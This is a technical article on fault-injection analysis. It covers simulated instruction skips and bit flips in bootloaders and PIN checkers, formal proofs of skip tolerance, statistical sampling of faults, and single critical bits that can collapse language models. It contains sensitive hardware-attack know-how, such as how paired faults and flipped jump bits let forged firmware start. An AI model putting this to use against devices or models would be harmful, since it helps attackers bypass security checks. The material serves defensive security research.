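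In one PIN checker, the tool found nine vulnerable points. Ledger changed how the program stored "true" and "false", from a single bit to longer patterns with extra bits for detecting errors, and two vulnerable points remained. They came from a check of the PIN's length that returned "true" for an empty PIN. After the programmers handled that case separately, the tool found no vulnerable points.

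The loop doesn't always end so neatly in larger programs. MCUboot is an open-source bootloader for small devices, and its automatic tests skip instructions at one address after another and check whether a corrupted image (a copy of the firmware with a changed signature) starts. Ban (2020), in *HW Fault Injection Mitigation*, gave results for three levels of protection:

| Protection | Simulated skips | Runs that started the corrupted image |
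|---|---|---|
| Off | 560 | 31 |
| Low | 855 | 12 |
| Medium | 1,275 | 3 |

The number of tests rose because the protections consist of instructions that a fault could also skip. Three exploitable skips remained at the medium level. The tests covered only the code between certain labels, so Ban listed testing beyond them as a possible improvement. According to MCUboot's documentation, the automatic test reports "passed" whenever the simulation ran properly, even if the corrupted image started, so somebody has to read the summary to find out whether it did.

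### Why this is possible for small programs

An attacker can vary the strength, position and timing of an electromagnetic pulse continuously, so nobody can try every pulse. A fault model replaces these possibilities with a finite list of effects on the program. If the model is that any one executed instruction can be skipped, a bootloader that executes 10,489 instructions has 10,489 possible faults. The list of possible single-bit flips in a neural network's weights is also finite, but far longer.

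The list is useful only if each run is quick. *InjectV* (Lentini, Fardo and colleagues, 2026) simulated a whole computer with its operating system to test a PIN checker. Each run took 30 seconds on average, even when starting from a saved state of the machine after startup. The researchers used recordings of normal runs to pick out moments when a fault seemed likely to matter, such as just before a decision, instead of trying every fault. Of the 46,067 faults they chose, 48 were successful attacks, compared with only 2 of the same number of random faults. This is a good way to find weaknesses when time is short, but even if all the chosen faults had been harmless, the faults left out could still have been dangerous.

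Simulated runs are also repeatable. ARMORY restores the same state before each injection, so any difference between a faulted run and the normal one comes from the fault. On a real chip, an engineer may not know which instruction a pulse affected, and the same pulse may have a different effect the next time.

Even in a simulation, the records have to show what each fault changed. *Efficient and Implementation-Hardened RBLWE on Commodity Cortex-M Microcontrollers* (2026) reports 2,678 simulated faults in a protected encryption program. Some set a value to zero, but the records didn't include the original value. If it was already zero, the fault changed nothing, and the program's safe behaviour in that run is no evidence that its protections work.

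The outcome of every run must also be checkable automatically, as it is for the bootloader. An engineer still has to choose carefully what counts as a failure. For the PIN checker, Lentini and colleagues counted a fault as successful if it got a wrong PIN accepted. They also counted faults that reset the number of remaining tries, because an attacker with unlimited tries can eventually guess the PIN. In the encryption program, none of the simulated faults bypassed the authentication, but six skips silently corrupted a valid output. The engineer has to decide before the campaign starts whether such corruption counts as a failure, based on what the program is for.

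## What a clean result proves about a program

A campaign is clean if it ends with an empty list of exploitable faults. What the engineer then knows can be written down exactly. Let B be the binary, meaning the file of machine code that runs on the chip. Let s be the state in which the run starts, including the input, let F be the fault model, and let C be the failure condition. A clean campaign establishes that:

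for every fault f in F: C is false when B runs from s with fault f

A clean result is a proof by checking every case, so it doesn't rely on sampling or probability. If the fault model is "the processor skips any one of these 10,489 instructions", the engineer has tested all 10,489 skips.

But the claim covers only one binary, one starting state, one fault at a time and one failure condition, and it assumes that the emulator behaves like the chip. Changing any of these can make the claim false.

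### A different kind of fault

Hoffmann and colleagues protected their bootloader in two ways. One was to duplicate every instruction, so that if the processor skips one copy, the other still does the work. The other was control-flow checking, which tries to ensure that the parts of a program run in the intended order. It divides the program into blocks, gives each block a random number as its signature, and reserves a register to hold the signature of the current block. When the program passes from block A to block B, it updates the register:

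new value = old value XOR (signature of A XOR signature of B)

XOR compares two numbers bit by bit and gives a 1 wherever they differ. If A's signature is 0110 and B's is 1010, the XOR of the two is 1100. A program that enters B from A computes 0110 XOR 1100 = 1010, which is B's signature. If a fault makes it jump into B from a block with the signature 0011, it computes 0011 XOR 1100 = 1111 instead, and the check at the start of B detects the fault.

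Duplication worked against the faults it was designed for. At compiler settings O2 and O3, the unprotected bootloader had one exploitable skip that lasted for a single execution, and the duplicated version had none. However, ARMORY also tested bit flips in the same programs, and the table gives the number of exploitable flips that lasted for a single execution.

| Compiler setting | Unprotected | Duplication | Control-flow checking | Both |
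|---|---|---|---|---|
| O1 | 15 | 262 | 0 | 0 |
| O2 | 4 | 87 | 0 | 0 |
| O3 | 6 | 369 | 0 | 0 |
| Os | 1 | 213 | 0 | 0 |

Duplication made the run at O1 about three times as long, so there were about three times as many bits to flip. That explains only part of a seventeenfold increase. In the O2 version, Hoffmann and colleagues found many exploitable flips in jump instructions inside the checksum calculation. The flip changed the jump's target to the middle of a 32-bit instruction further on. The second half of that instruction happened to be a valid 16-bit instruction, so the processor carried on from there. The jump had skipped the checksum comparison, so the processor started the forged firmware.

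Across all 24 fault models, duplication raised the number of exploitable faults from 21 to 111 at O2 and from 8 to 233 at Os. An engineer who tested only skips would have thought the bootloader had become safer.

How much this matters depends on whether an attacker can flip a chosen bit. Hoffmann and colleagues wrote that nobody had reported reliable, targeted bit flips from physical fault injection. But Liu and colleagues cite laser experiments from 2020 in which researchers replaced instructions in a controlled way, which is at least as powerful as flipping a chosen bit.

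Control-flow checking did better in the bootloader, where it left five exploitable faults at O2, five at O3 and four at Os, counting all 24 models. One of the faults at Os was a permanent instruction skip. With both protections, two faults remained at each of these three settings, and in both a register kept a damaged value for the whole run. At O2, the bootloader with both protections executed 74,632 instructions, about seven times as many as without them.

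Every combination of the same protections increased the total number of exploitable faults in the AES encryption program. At O1, duplication removed all 568 exploitable skips but raised exploitable bit flips from 8,082 to 11,060. Control-flow checking raised skips to 572 and flips to 9,185. Neither method is meant to protect data, and an attacker breaks AES by damaging data. A protection that works well in one program may therefore not help in another.

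### The same code at a different address

Hoffmann and colleagues also moved the bootloader's checksum function from below the rest of the program in memory to above it, without changing the code. At O3 this created ten more exploitable faults (they give the totals as 17 and 27, although their tables add up to 21 and 31). At O1 it reduced the number of exploitable single-execution bit flips from 15 to 2, but also made a new one possible. The move changed the distance stored in one jump, and flipping one bit of the new distance made the jump land where the bootloader starts the firmware.

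A program called a linker, not the programmer, usually chooses these addresses when it joins the compiled pieces into one file. A clean result therefore applies only to the exact file the engineer tested. If someone rebuilds the program with a newer compiler or adds an unrelated function, the addresses may shift and the engineer has to run the campaign again. Repeating it is easy for a bootloader that takes seconds or minutes to test, and an automatic build system can do it after every build.

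The move hardly mattered in AES, because damaging one byte of data doesn't depend on where a jump lands. The largest change affected 8 faults out of many thousands.

Tools that analyse a program before it becomes machine code have no information about addresses. Liu and colleagues tried one such tool, Lazart, on their two PIN programs. In the hardened version, Lazart reported that a fault could turn "failure" into "success", although the two values differ in all eight bits. In the original version, it missed a possible fault in the register that holds the returned value.

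### Two faults in one run

All these results cover only one fault per run. An attacker with good equipment can cause two. Hoffmann and colleagues used ARMORY to look for pairs of faults that are harmless separately but exploitable together.

In one pair of faults in the bootloader, the first made the program skip the checksum calculation, so the space reserved for the result still contained only zeros. This fault alone doesn't help an attacker, because the program then compares the zeros with the expected checksum and finds a mismatch. The second fault made the program look for the expected checksum in a different place, which also happened to contain only zeros. The bootloader compared zeros with zeros, found no difference and started the forged firmware. A person reading the code would be very unlikely to think of this combination.

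Searching for such combinations is expensive. If there are n injection points and m faults in a run, the number of combinations is roughly:

nᵐ × m!

The first factor is the number of ways to place m faults. The second, m factorial, is 1 × 2 × … × m, the number of orders in which m different kinds of fault can occur. The order matters because a skip followed by a damaged byte may not have the same effect as a damaged byte followed by a skip. With the 10,489 injection points for skips at O1, the formula gives:

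one fault: 10,489

two faults: about 220 million

three faults: about 7 trillion

Hoffmann and colleagues call this formula very pessimistic. The order of two faults doesn't matter if both are of the same kind, or if both are permanent and so present from the start. ARMORY also skips any pair containing a fault already known to be exploitable alone, since the attacker wouldn't need the other one. These shortcuts made their tests up to a hundred times faster. But the first fault can send the program down a new path with new injection points, so ARMORY has to list the injection points again after each first fault.

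Even without the fault models that target single bits, testing all pairs of faults in the unprotected bootloader took between 8 and 24 hours, depending on the compiler setting. The protected bootloader had the best results for single faults, but pairs were not tested because it was too large to finish in a reasonable time. At O2, it has seven times as many instructions as the unprotected version and so about 48 times as many pairs, and each run can also take up to seven times as long. A campaign that took a day on the unprotected version would therefore take between seven weeks and eleven months.

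This gap matters because an attacker can defeat duplication with two faults, by skipping an instruction and then its copy. Some designers add random delays to make it hard to time two faults precisely. But ARMORY found many pairs in which only one fault needed precise timing and the other could happen at almost any point in a long stretch of the program.

### A failure condition that misses something

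A campaign can detect only the failures its failure condition describes. The bootloader's condition doesn't cover a fault that reveals a secret key, or one that stops the device from starting genuine firmware, so ARMORY would count both as harmless. It would also miss a failure that happened after the run's time limit, or at an address the engineer hadn't listed.

One remedy is a very broad condition, such as "the program produces any unexpected output", but that also counts many faults that don't help an attacker. Liu and colleagues found that some existing tools mark nearly every line of a program as vulnerable. A programmer can't tell from such a report which lines to fix. A clean result is more valuable under a broad condition, but few programs will ever produce one.

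### Simulated faults and real ones

A clean result also assumes that the emulator behaves like the real chip. When a fault leads to an instruction whose effect ARM leaves undefined, ARMORY stops the run and counts the fault as not exploitable, but a real chip will continue in some way that could be exploitable.

Hoffmann and colleagues measured what two chips did in several undefined cases and found that they sometimes behaved differently. For example, some instructions copy a list of registers to or from memory, and a fault can leave that list empty. One chip then used a particular register anyway, while the other did nothing. When the researchers added the second chip's behaviour to the emulator, ARMORY found six more exploitable faults in one duplicated version of the bootloader. In all six, a flipped bit caused a jump past the end of the code, into a table of constants for the checksum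 calculation. The processor executed these constants as instructions, including some that would have stopped the standard emulator, until part of another constant happened to encode a jump to just after the checksum comparison.

The fault model may also describe physical disturbances poorly. In *Combined Software and Hardware Fault Injection Vulnerability Detection*, Given-Wilson, Jafri and Legay tested this by attacking the same code in simulation and on a real ARM chip. Their main example was a short function that should always return one value, and an attack succeeded if it returned a specific other value.

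The simulation applied five fault models at every position in the function: zeroing one byte, zeroing four bytes, setting one byte to all ones, flipping one bit, and skipping an instruction. This produced 528 altered versions of the function, and 66 of the attacks succeeded. The researchers then held a probe over the real chip and fired electromagnetic pulses at it, moving the timing in steps of four billionths of a second and making 200 attempts at each step. They fired 59,620 pulses in about five hours, and fewer than 1 in 200 succeeded.

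No single fault model matched the results on the chip. Setting a byte to zero and skipping an instruction came closest, especially in combination, while bit flips and bytes of all ones matched poorly. Pulses apparently don't always cause the same kind of fault. A clean campaign for skips alone would be weak evidence that this chip could withstand a pulse, so the engineer should test every kind of fault that the disturbance might plausibly produce.

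The simulation also raised false alarms. For instance, some bit flips near the start of the function succeeded in simulation, but no pulse there did. False alarms waste an engineer's time but don't undermine a clean result. Missed attacks would, but Given-Wilson and colleagues report none, since at least one of the fault models produced the attacker's value wherever a pulse did.

This is encouraging, but the evidence comes from two small programs on one chip, and they could only estimate which instruction each pulse had hit. Their table also doesn't support their claim that the simulation caught every place where a pulse made the function return some other wrong value. Pulses during the last two instructions produced wrong values, but none of the simulated faults there did. A likely reason is that the failure condition was slightly wrong and checked one register just before the program copied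 its value to the register that holds the final result.

Simulation is still a good way to decide where to aim. Given-Wilson and colleagues calculated that 210 pulses guided by the simulation would have been enough to find the weakness with 99.9% probability.

Attackers with real equipment can also test a whole product. In August 2024, Raspberry Pi offered $10,000 to anyone who could extract a secret from its new RP2350 chip, which has a secure bootloader and hardware to resist fault injection. According to *Raspberry Pi Announces the Winners of Its RP2350 Capture the Flag Contest*, nobody had claimed the prize by the deadline, so the company doubled it and extended the contest to the end of the year. Five independent attacks then defeated the chip's security. Four were valid entries, and Tom's Hardware's *Raspberry Pi's RP2350 Hacking Challenge results announced* reports that each received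 the full $20,000.

*Security through Transparency* (Muench, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) confirms that fault injection worked despite the dedicated protections. Raspberry Pi's account of the results, also titled *Security through transparency*, traces one weakness to the binary rather than the source code. The compiler had arranged the instructions in an "unlucky" way, so that skipping either of two particular instructions was enough to make the chip malfunction. *Of Boot Vectors and Double Glitches*, a talk at the Chaos Computer Club, describes another attack that needed two faults. A new revision of the chip includes protections against the attacks. The weaknesses were already there when the contest's first deadline passed with the prize unclaimed, so an unclaimed prize is weak evidence of security.

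### From one input to every input

A clean result also depends on the input. Suppose the PIN stored in a lock is 1234, and an engineer runs a skip campaign with the wrong guess 9999. Skipping the jump after one mismatch doesn't open the lock, because the other three digits are wrong too. With the guess 1239, only the last digit is wrong, so skipping the jump after that mismatch opens the lock.

Only 36 of the 9,999 wrong guesses differ from the PIN in exactly one digit, so an engineer who picked a wrong guess at random would have a 99.6% chance of missing this weakness. The remedy is to repeat the campaign for every wrong guess, which a computer can easily do for a PIN. Testing every input is impossible for the bootloader, which reads 128 bytes of firmware and so has 2¹⁰²⁴ possible inputs, of which Hoffmann and colleagues used one.

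A mathematical proof can cover every input because it treats the input as an unknown, like x in algebra. For example, Moro and colleagues proved that duplication protects a program against any single instruction skip, and Hoffmann and colleagues took the method from them.

The method relies on *idempotent* instructions, which have the same effect whether the processor executes them once or several times. "Copy register 1 into register 2" is idempotent, so the program can simply contain it twice. "Add 1 to *i*" isn't, because doing it twice adds 2. The programmer first has to split it into two idempotent steps and then duplicate each of them:

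1. Put *i* + 1 into *t*.
2. Put *i* + 1 into *t*.
3. Copy *t* into *i*.
4. Copy *t* into *i*.

Skipping any one of these four instructions makes no difference, whatever the value of *i*. If the same is true of every group of instructions in the program, then no single skip can change what the program does, for any input. The same reasoning applies to any number of skips, as long as no two are consecutive.

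Not every instruction fits this pattern. On some processors, such as the widely used RISC-V family, a function call can leave its result in the same register that held its input, so a second copy of the call would run the function on the wrong input. Programmers can also make mistakes when they apply the method by hand. It is therefore useful to prove that a particular finished binary is safe.

### A machine-checked proof with skipped instructions

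In *LAPSE*, Averill, Buzzetti and colleagues (2026) did this for several small RISC-V routines. They wrote the proofs in Rocq, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. Their proofs concern the machine code and allow the processor to skip an instruction, whereas most proofs about software concern the source code and assume that the hardware works.

One routine comes from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. It compares two stretches of memory, *a* and *b*, of the same length. The specification, which states what the routine must do, is a single line:

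the result is 0 if and only if a[i] = b[i] for every i < length

The routine starts with a result of 0. On each pass through a loop, it takes one byte from each side and computes their XOR, which is 0 only if the bytes are equal. It then ORs this into the result, which keeps every 1 bit that has appeared, so later bytes can't erase a difference.

To prove that this works for every length, Averill and colleagues used an *invariant*, a statement that is true each time the program reaches a certain point. Here the invariant is that after k passes, the result is 0 if and only if the first k bytes are equal. The proof has three parts:

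- The invariant is true at the start, when k is 0 and the routine hasn't compared anything.
- If it is true after k passes, it is true after k + 1.
- When the loop ends, k equals the length, so the invariant is the same as the specification.

LAPSE includes faults by adding a counter for the number of skips that can still happen. At every instruction, the proof splits into two cases. The processor either executes the instruction normally or skips it, and a skip lowers the counter by one. The proof has to reach the same conclusion in both cases.

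If the proof steps through n instructions and allows up to k skips, there can be up to nᵏ times as many cases. The same kind of growth stopped ARMORY from testing pairs in the protected bootloader, but a proof can often handle many cases with the same argument. If a routine consists of duplicated instructions, the copy repairs the damage from a skip, and the reasoning for the fault-free program works again. LAPSE repeats that reasoning automatically in each case.

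For the OpenSSL routine, duplication increased the number of instructions from 14 to 38. An expert spent about an hour on the ordinary proof and another 15 minutes on the version with one skipped instruction. Averill and colleagues then proved that the routine also tolerates two skips if they aren't consecutive, reusing nearly all of the earlier proof.

A password checker was harder to verify. It runs the comparison three times and accepts the password if at most one finds a difference. A skip can spoil one comparison, but the other two still decide the result. Most of the comparison routine wasn't duplicated this time, so the proof had to keep track of whether a skip had already happened, and in which comparison. The proof took a less experienced user 12 hours.

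### What remains an assumption

In the notation used for a clean campaign, a proof of this kind establishes that:

for every starting state s that the specification allows, and every fault f in F: C is false when B runs from s with fault f

Here C is true if the routine breaks its specification. The proof no longer depends on one particular input, but it still depends on F, C and B.

The fault model still matters. Moro and colleagues proved that duplicating instructions protects against single instruction skips, and ARMORY's results agree. But the same duplication raised the number of exploitable bit flips in the bootloader at O1 from 15 to 262. This does not contradict the proof, which does not cover bit flips.

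LAPSE currently covers only skips of single instructions. Averill and colleagues note that an apparent skip on a real chip is often a corrupted instruction that does nothing important, and that a corrupted instruction can also have side effects that their model leaves out. Damaged registers would be much harder to include because they could add several hundred cases at each step. Memory damage would need carefully chosen limits, because if a fault could change all of memory at any time, almost no program that uses memory could be proved safe. The proofs also assume that the processor otherwise follows its published description and that features such as out-of-order execution don't contribute to faults.

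Proofs in the system that LAPSE builds on typically show *partial correctness*, which means that the result is right if the routine finishes, but the routine might never finish. That is acceptable for a lock, which stays shut if its program hangs, but it would be dangerous in a car's brakes.

Finally, the specification itself has to be right. The OpenSSL routine is designed to take the same time whether or not the bytes match, so that an attacker can't learn anything by timing it. The specification covers only the result, so the proof doesn't show that this property still holds when an instruction is skipped. Another routine in the study copies data if a control value is 1. Its specification, as Averill and colleagues print it, requires the copy to be correct but doesn't require the rest of memory to stay the same. A routine that made the correct copy but also overwrote the data next to it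 would meet this specification.

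## Listing and sampling faults in neural network weights

A stored weight is a row of bits, so an engineer can run a single-fault campaign on a neural network in much the same way as on a bootloader. Ruospo, Pappalardo and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability of Deep Neural Networks*, describe a tool that does this for two small networks. One is based on LeNet, which recognises handwritten digits, and the other is a version of YOLO, which finds objects in photographs. The tool works as follows:

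1. Run the undamaged network on a set of test images and save its answers.
2. Damage one bit of one weight.
3. Run the same images again and compare the answers with the saved ones.
4. Restore the bit and return to step 2 with the next fault.

For the digit network, Ruospo and colleagues call a fault *masked* if nothing changes, *safe* if the network's confidence in its top answer shifts by less than 5%, and *unsafe* if the confidence shifts by more or the top answer changes. A tool can check this automatically, but it compares the damaged network with the undamaged one rather than with the correct answers. If the undamaged network mistakes a 7 for a 1 and a fault corrects this, the tool counts the fault as unsafe.

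A fault's effect depends heavily on which bit it hits. These networks store each weight in 32 bits: one for the sign, eight for the exponent (the power of two that sets the number's size) and 23 for the digits. Flipping the highest exponent bit of 0.5 turns it into about 1.7 × 10³⁸, while flipping the last digit bit changes it by less than a ten-millionth. In both networks, every unsafe fault that Ruospo and colleagues found was in an exponent bit.

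### The length of the list

Ruospo and colleagues used faults that leave a bit stuck at 0 or stuck at 1. The largest layer of the digit network has 3,211,264 weights, so its list contains:

3,211,264 weights × 32 bits × 2 = 205,520,896 faults

Half of the stuck-at faults do nothing, because a bit that is already 0 doesn't change when it sticks at 0. The percentage of unsafe faults is therefore half of what a list of bit flips would give.

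The digit network took about 47 milliseconds per image, and the researchers tested each fault on 37 images, which took about 1.7 seconds. At that speed, even for a network that only reads digits, one machine would need more than eleven years to test every fault in the four layers.

Now take a language model with 8 billion weights of 8 bits each, and suppose that testing one fault takes one second:

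single flips: 8 billion × 8 = 64 billion, or about 2,000 machine-years

pairs of flips: (64 billion)² / 2 ≈ 2 × 10²¹, or about 65 trillion machine-years

The first figure is large, but the runs are independent, so a company with 20,000 suitable machines could finish the single flips in about five weeks. However, one second per run allows perhaps one short reply. Checking each damaged model on 1,000 harmful requests would take 1,000 times as long, or about a century on the same machines. As Ruospo and colleagues point out, even a small update to a network's weights could change the results, so the company would have to repeat the tests for every new version.

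No number of machines could test every pair of bit flips, yet pairs can't be ignored. Error-correcting codes can repair many single flips before the network uses the damaged weight, but Angione, Bernardi and colleagues (2025) write in *Special Session* that multi-bit flips occur in newer chips and that today's codes can't detect or correct them. They consider it infeasible to cover every possible fault when a model with about a trillion weights runs on chips with billions of transistors.

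### Removing whole neurons

The list is much shorter if each fault disables a whole neuron instead of flipping a bit. Suppose a network has two million neurons and the engineer tests each fault for a minute, which is long enough to try several requests. The campaign takes two million minutes, or just under four machine-years, so 100 machines could finish it in two weeks.

Disabling a neuron usually means setting its activation to zero, but a fault could also force it to 0.3, −50 or any other number, and each of these might have a different effect. The engineer therefore has to fix the values in advance to get a finite list of faults. Including every value that a 16-bit number can represent would give 65,536 faults per neuron and 131 billion in total, twice as many as the single-bit flips. Testing only zero makes the campaign small enough to run, but it leaves open what happens when a neuron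 is stuck at a high value.

Testing every combination of neuron faults is no easier than testing every combination of bit faults. A layer of 100 neurons has 2¹⁰⁰ subsets, about 10³⁰. In *The Probabilistic Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in The Continuous Limit* (2019), El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues considered only the average error when each neuron has some probability of dropping to zero, instead of testing every subset. They proved that even estimating this average to a fixed accuracy is NP-hard in general, so no known method stays fast for every large network.

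They got around this by assuming that neurons rarely fail, fail independently and sit in wide layers where neighbours do similar work. The average error is then roughly the failure probability times the sum of the neurons' separate effects. This approximation is good when the work is spread across many neurons, but it isn't safe to assume that when the analysis is meant to find out whether one neuron does something no other neuron does.

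### How many faults to sample

Short of a mathematical proof that covers all the faults at once, an engineer who can't test the whole list usually tests a random sample. Leveugle, Calvez and colleagues (2009), in *Statistical Fault Injection*, set out how to calculate the number of faults to inject. Researchers who test neural networks still use their formula:

n = N / (1 + e² × (N − 1) / (t² × p × (1 − p)))

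Here n is the size of the sample and N is the number of faults on the full list. The margin of error is e, so e = 0.01 means the estimate should be within one percentage point of the true failure rate. The value of t depends on the confidence level the engineer wants, and is 1.96 for 95% and about 2.576 for 99%. The share of faults the engineer expects to cause a failure is p. If that share is unknown, engineers usually set p to 0.5, because p × (1 − p) is largest there and the sample is then big enough whatever the true rate is.

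With a margin of one percentage point and p = 0.5, the formula gives:

| List of faults | N | Sample for 95% confidence | Sample for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layer of YOLO | 27,648 | 7,128 | 10,368 |
| Largest layer of the digit network | 205,520,896 | 9,604 | 16,588 |
| Language model with 8 billion weights | 64 billion | 9,604 | 16,589 |

The required sample size hardly grows once the list of faults is long, just as a poll of a large country needs about as many people as a poll of a small one. At one second per fault, testing 16,589 flips takes less than five hours, compared with 2,000 years for the full list.

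The sample of faults has to be random, and the result applies only to the inputs the engineer used. Ruospo and colleagues tested YOLO on seven images. One, a cluttered scene with several horses, had noticeably more unsafe faults than the others, and some faults made the network report a single sheep.

### Fewer injections for the same estimate

Engineers often want to know which layers and bit positions are most vulnerable, so that they can protect those first. This requires a separate estimate for each combination of layer and bit position, which can take hundreds of thousands of injections in total, even for a small network.

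In *TreeFI*, Bires, Traiola and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of planning a fault-injection campaign on ResNet8, a small network that sorts images into ten classes. They counted a fault as a failure if it changed the network's top answer, and aimed for a margin of error of one percentage point with 99% confidence.

| Method | Flips injected into ResNet8's weights | Time |
|---|---|---|
| One-shot | 753,050 | 14 h 34 min |
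| Iterative | 1,043,629 | 20 h 6 min |
| TreeFI | 79,426 | 1 h 30 min |

The one-shot method fixes the number of injections for each layer and bit position before the campaign starts, based on a rough estimate of how much each bit matters. The iterative method starts with a small sample that gives only a five-point margin of error, and the results determine how many more injections are needed. This method can waste many early injections on bits that turn out to be harmless, and the engineer can't tell beforehand how long the campaign will take.

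TreeFI also uses the value stored in each weight. Flipping the highest exponent bit turns 0.5 into an enormous number but turns 2 into 0. Testing thousands of weights near 0.5 separately is wasteful if the flip affects them all similarly. For each layer and bit position, TreeFI therefore divides the weights into ranges in which a flip changes the stored value by a similar amount. It finds the boundaries with a regression tree, an algorithm that repeatedly splits a range where the two sides differ most. This step doesn't require running the network.

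TreeFI then gives each range a risk score r between 0 and 1, which is higher if flips in that range cause larger changes. If W is the share of the layer's weights that fall in the range, the number of injections there is proportional to:

W × √(r × (1 − r))

Suppose 90% of the weights are in a range with r = 0.01 and 10% are in a range with r = 0.5. The formula gives about 0.09 for the first range and 0.05 for the second, so the second gets more than a third of the injections despite having only a tenth of the weights. Outcomes are hardest to predict at r = 0.5, so each test there is more informative.

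The last step corrects for this uneven sampling by multiplying each range's measured failure rate by its share of the weights and adding the results. If 0.1% of the flips in the first range and 40% of those in the second cause failures, the estimate for the layer and bit position is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 40%, or about 4.1%.

On ResNet8's weights, TreeFI's estimates differed from those of the other two methods by less than 0.04 percentage points on average. Bires and colleagues didn't test every weight fault, so they could compare the three methods' estimates only with each other, not with the true values. They did run an exhaustive campaign for faults in ResNet8's activations, which took 9,437,184 injections. TreeFI needed 34,934 injections to estimate the same results, and its average errors were well within the one-point target.

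### A failure rate is not a list of exploitable faults

Bires and colleagues wanted to estimate a failure rate, and sampling is a good way to do that. The bootloader campaigns were meant to find out whether any exploitable fault existed, and sampling is nearly useless for that if such faults are rare.

Suppose exactly one of the 64 billion bits in a language model would disable a safeguard if it flipped. The probability that a sample of 16,589 different bits includes that one is:

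16,589 / 64,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00000026

That is about 2.6 in ten million. The engineer would have to test half the list to have a 50% chance of finding the bit. Even if the model had a million such bits, the sample would miss all of them about 77% of the time, and the engineer would report a failure rate of 0%, give or take one percentage point. That report would be correct, even though an attacker could use any of the million bits.

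TreeFI uses fewer injections, but that doesn't help here and may make matters worse. It makes few injections where the stored number barely changes, because nearly all of those flips are expected to be harmless, and few where r is close to 1, because nearly all of those are expected to cause failures. This is efficient for estimating a failure rate, but it would probably miss an unexpected exploitable fault in a rarely tested range.

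*Analyzing the Single Event Upset Vulnerability of Binarized Neural Networks* (Souvatzoglou, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2021) provides a rare comparison of sampled and exhaustive results on the same system. The network recognises handwritten digits and is *binarized*, meaning that each weight is a single bit. It runs on a chip whose circuits the user can rearrange by writing settings into a special memory. The settings that matter for this network occupy 1,940,316 bits, and flipping one changes the circuit rather than a weight.

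The researchers tested about a tenth of these bits and found that 0.23% of the flips made the network misread the digit. A sample of about 16,000, enough for a margin of error of one percentage point at 99% confidence, also gave 0.23%. So testing less than 1% of the list was enough to estimate the overall rate.

They then looked at the chip's flip-flops, which are small circuits that each hold one bit while the chip is working. This time they simulated every fault, flipping each of the 6,462 flip-flops in each of the 235 clock cycles it takes to classify a digit. Of these roughly 1.5 million faults, 0.12% caused a misreading. A sample with a five-point margin gave an estimate of 0.00%. By the formula, such a sample contains about 660 faults, so it had a 45% chance of including no critical fault. The estimate was within the margin, even though the sample included none of the roughly 1,800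 critical faults.

The exhaustive campaign also showed where the critical faults were. One 32-bit register caused most of those in the first layer. The layer uses it to compute the memory addresses of its weights, so a bit flip there makes the network read the wrong weights. Without that register, the share of critical faults would fall from 0.45% to 0.04%. Protecting it would add very little overhead, but an engineer who knew only the overall failure rate would have no reason to look there.

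An example from El-Mhamdi and colleagues shows how an average can hide a single point of failure. Suppose one network outputs the average of 100 neurons, each with an activation of 1, and another copies the activation of one neuron and ignores the other 99. If a random neuron drops to zero, both networks lose 1% of their output on average. The first always loses 1%, while the second has a 1% chance of losing everything and otherwise loses nothing.

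An average may be enough for accidental faults. Cosmic rays flip bits at random, so if only one bit in 64 billion is critical, a flip will almost certainly hit a different one. The carmakers' targets for hardware faults rest on the same kind of reasoning. But an average isn't enough when an attacker can choose which bit to flip, or to meet the FAA's rule against catastrophic single failures.

### Faults outside the weights

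A list of weight faults leaves out faults in the hardware that runs the network, such as those in a register that holds memory addresses. In *Evaluating Different Fault Injection Abstractions on the Assessment of DNN SW Hardening Strategies*, Esposito, Guerrero-Balaguera and colleagues (2024) measured how much such a list can miss. They ran three image-recognition networks on a graphics processor, sampled faults in the weights, and then tested every single stuck bit in the registers and arithmetic units that one thread of the program used.

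At most 10% of the weight faults changed a network's answer, compared with up to 31% of the hardware faults. In one network, nearly half of the register faults crashed the program, which no weight fault ever did. A likely reason is that a damaged weight is wrong only in the calculations that involve it, whereas many different numbers pass through a broken register.

Esposito and colleagues also tried three methods of making the networks more resistant to faults. The ranking of these methods changed completely depending on which kind of fault was injected. Even if a campaign tested all 64 billion bits of the weights and found no failures, it would therefore give little evidence about how the network would behave on a faulty processor.

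### Single bits that ruin a language model

In *Rotated Robustness*, Liu and Chen (2026) found some critical bits in language models without testing bits one at a time. They started with OPT-125M, a small language model with about 125 million weights. They stored the weights used in most of its matrix multiplications as 8-bit whole numbers from −128 to 127, which the software multiplies by a scale factor.

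In every trial, they flipped each bit of these weights with a probability of 3 in 10,000. The weights take up about 85 million bytes, so a typical trial flipped roughly 200,000 bits at once. They then measured the model's *perplexity* on a standard set of texts. The undamaged OPT-125M has a perplexity of about 25, which means, roughly, that it is as unsure of the next fragment of text as if it were choosing between 25 equally likely ones. Liu and Chen counted a perplexity above 100 as a collapse.

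Most trials stayed close to the normal score, despite 200,000 damaged bits. But 26 of the 500 trials collapsed, and in the worst one the perplexity reached 6,442. For representative collapses, Liu and Chen narrowed down the set of flips until they could test the remaining flips individually. They found single bits that could each cause a collapse. Flipping one of them in an otherwise undamaged model raised the perplexity from 25 to about 2,480.

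If every collapse came from one of these bits, about 180 critical bits out of about 680 million would explain the results. This is a rough estimate, since Liu and Chen didn't trace every collapse. If it is right, a standard sample of 16,589 single flips would have had less than a 1% chance of including any of them.

Flipping many bits together is much faster than testing them individually. The 500 trials together covered about 14% of all the bits, and about 10,000 trials would cover 95%, whereas testing the same bits one at a time would take hundreds of millions of runs. But a trial without a collapse doesn't prove that each of its flips is harmless, because damage to one weight may cancel or hide damage to another. The method also depends on the model usually surviving the 200,000 flips made alongside a harmful one.

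### One unusually large activation

In the collapses that Liu and Chen traced, all the critical bits belonged to weights that multiply the same activation, number 706 of the 768 that enter one of the model's layers. This activation reaches about 6, while its neighbours typically lie between −0.2 and 0.2.

The arithmetic of a neuron explains why this matters:

change in the neuron's sum = activation × change in the weight

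If a bit flip changes a weight by 0.5, the resulting error is 0.1 when the activation is 0.2, but 3 when the activation is 6. Later layers then use the wrong number. The error is largest when the activation is large and the flip hits the highest of the weight's eight bits, which changes the stored number by 128.

Liu and Chen found one critical bit in each of two larger models, Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, which have about 7 billion weights. In both cases, the damaged weight multiplied the largest of the several thousand activations entering its layer. Flipping the bit raised Llama's perplexity from about 5 to 21,800 and Qwen's from about 6 to 428,000. This pattern is expected from the arithmetic, though it has been seen in only three models.

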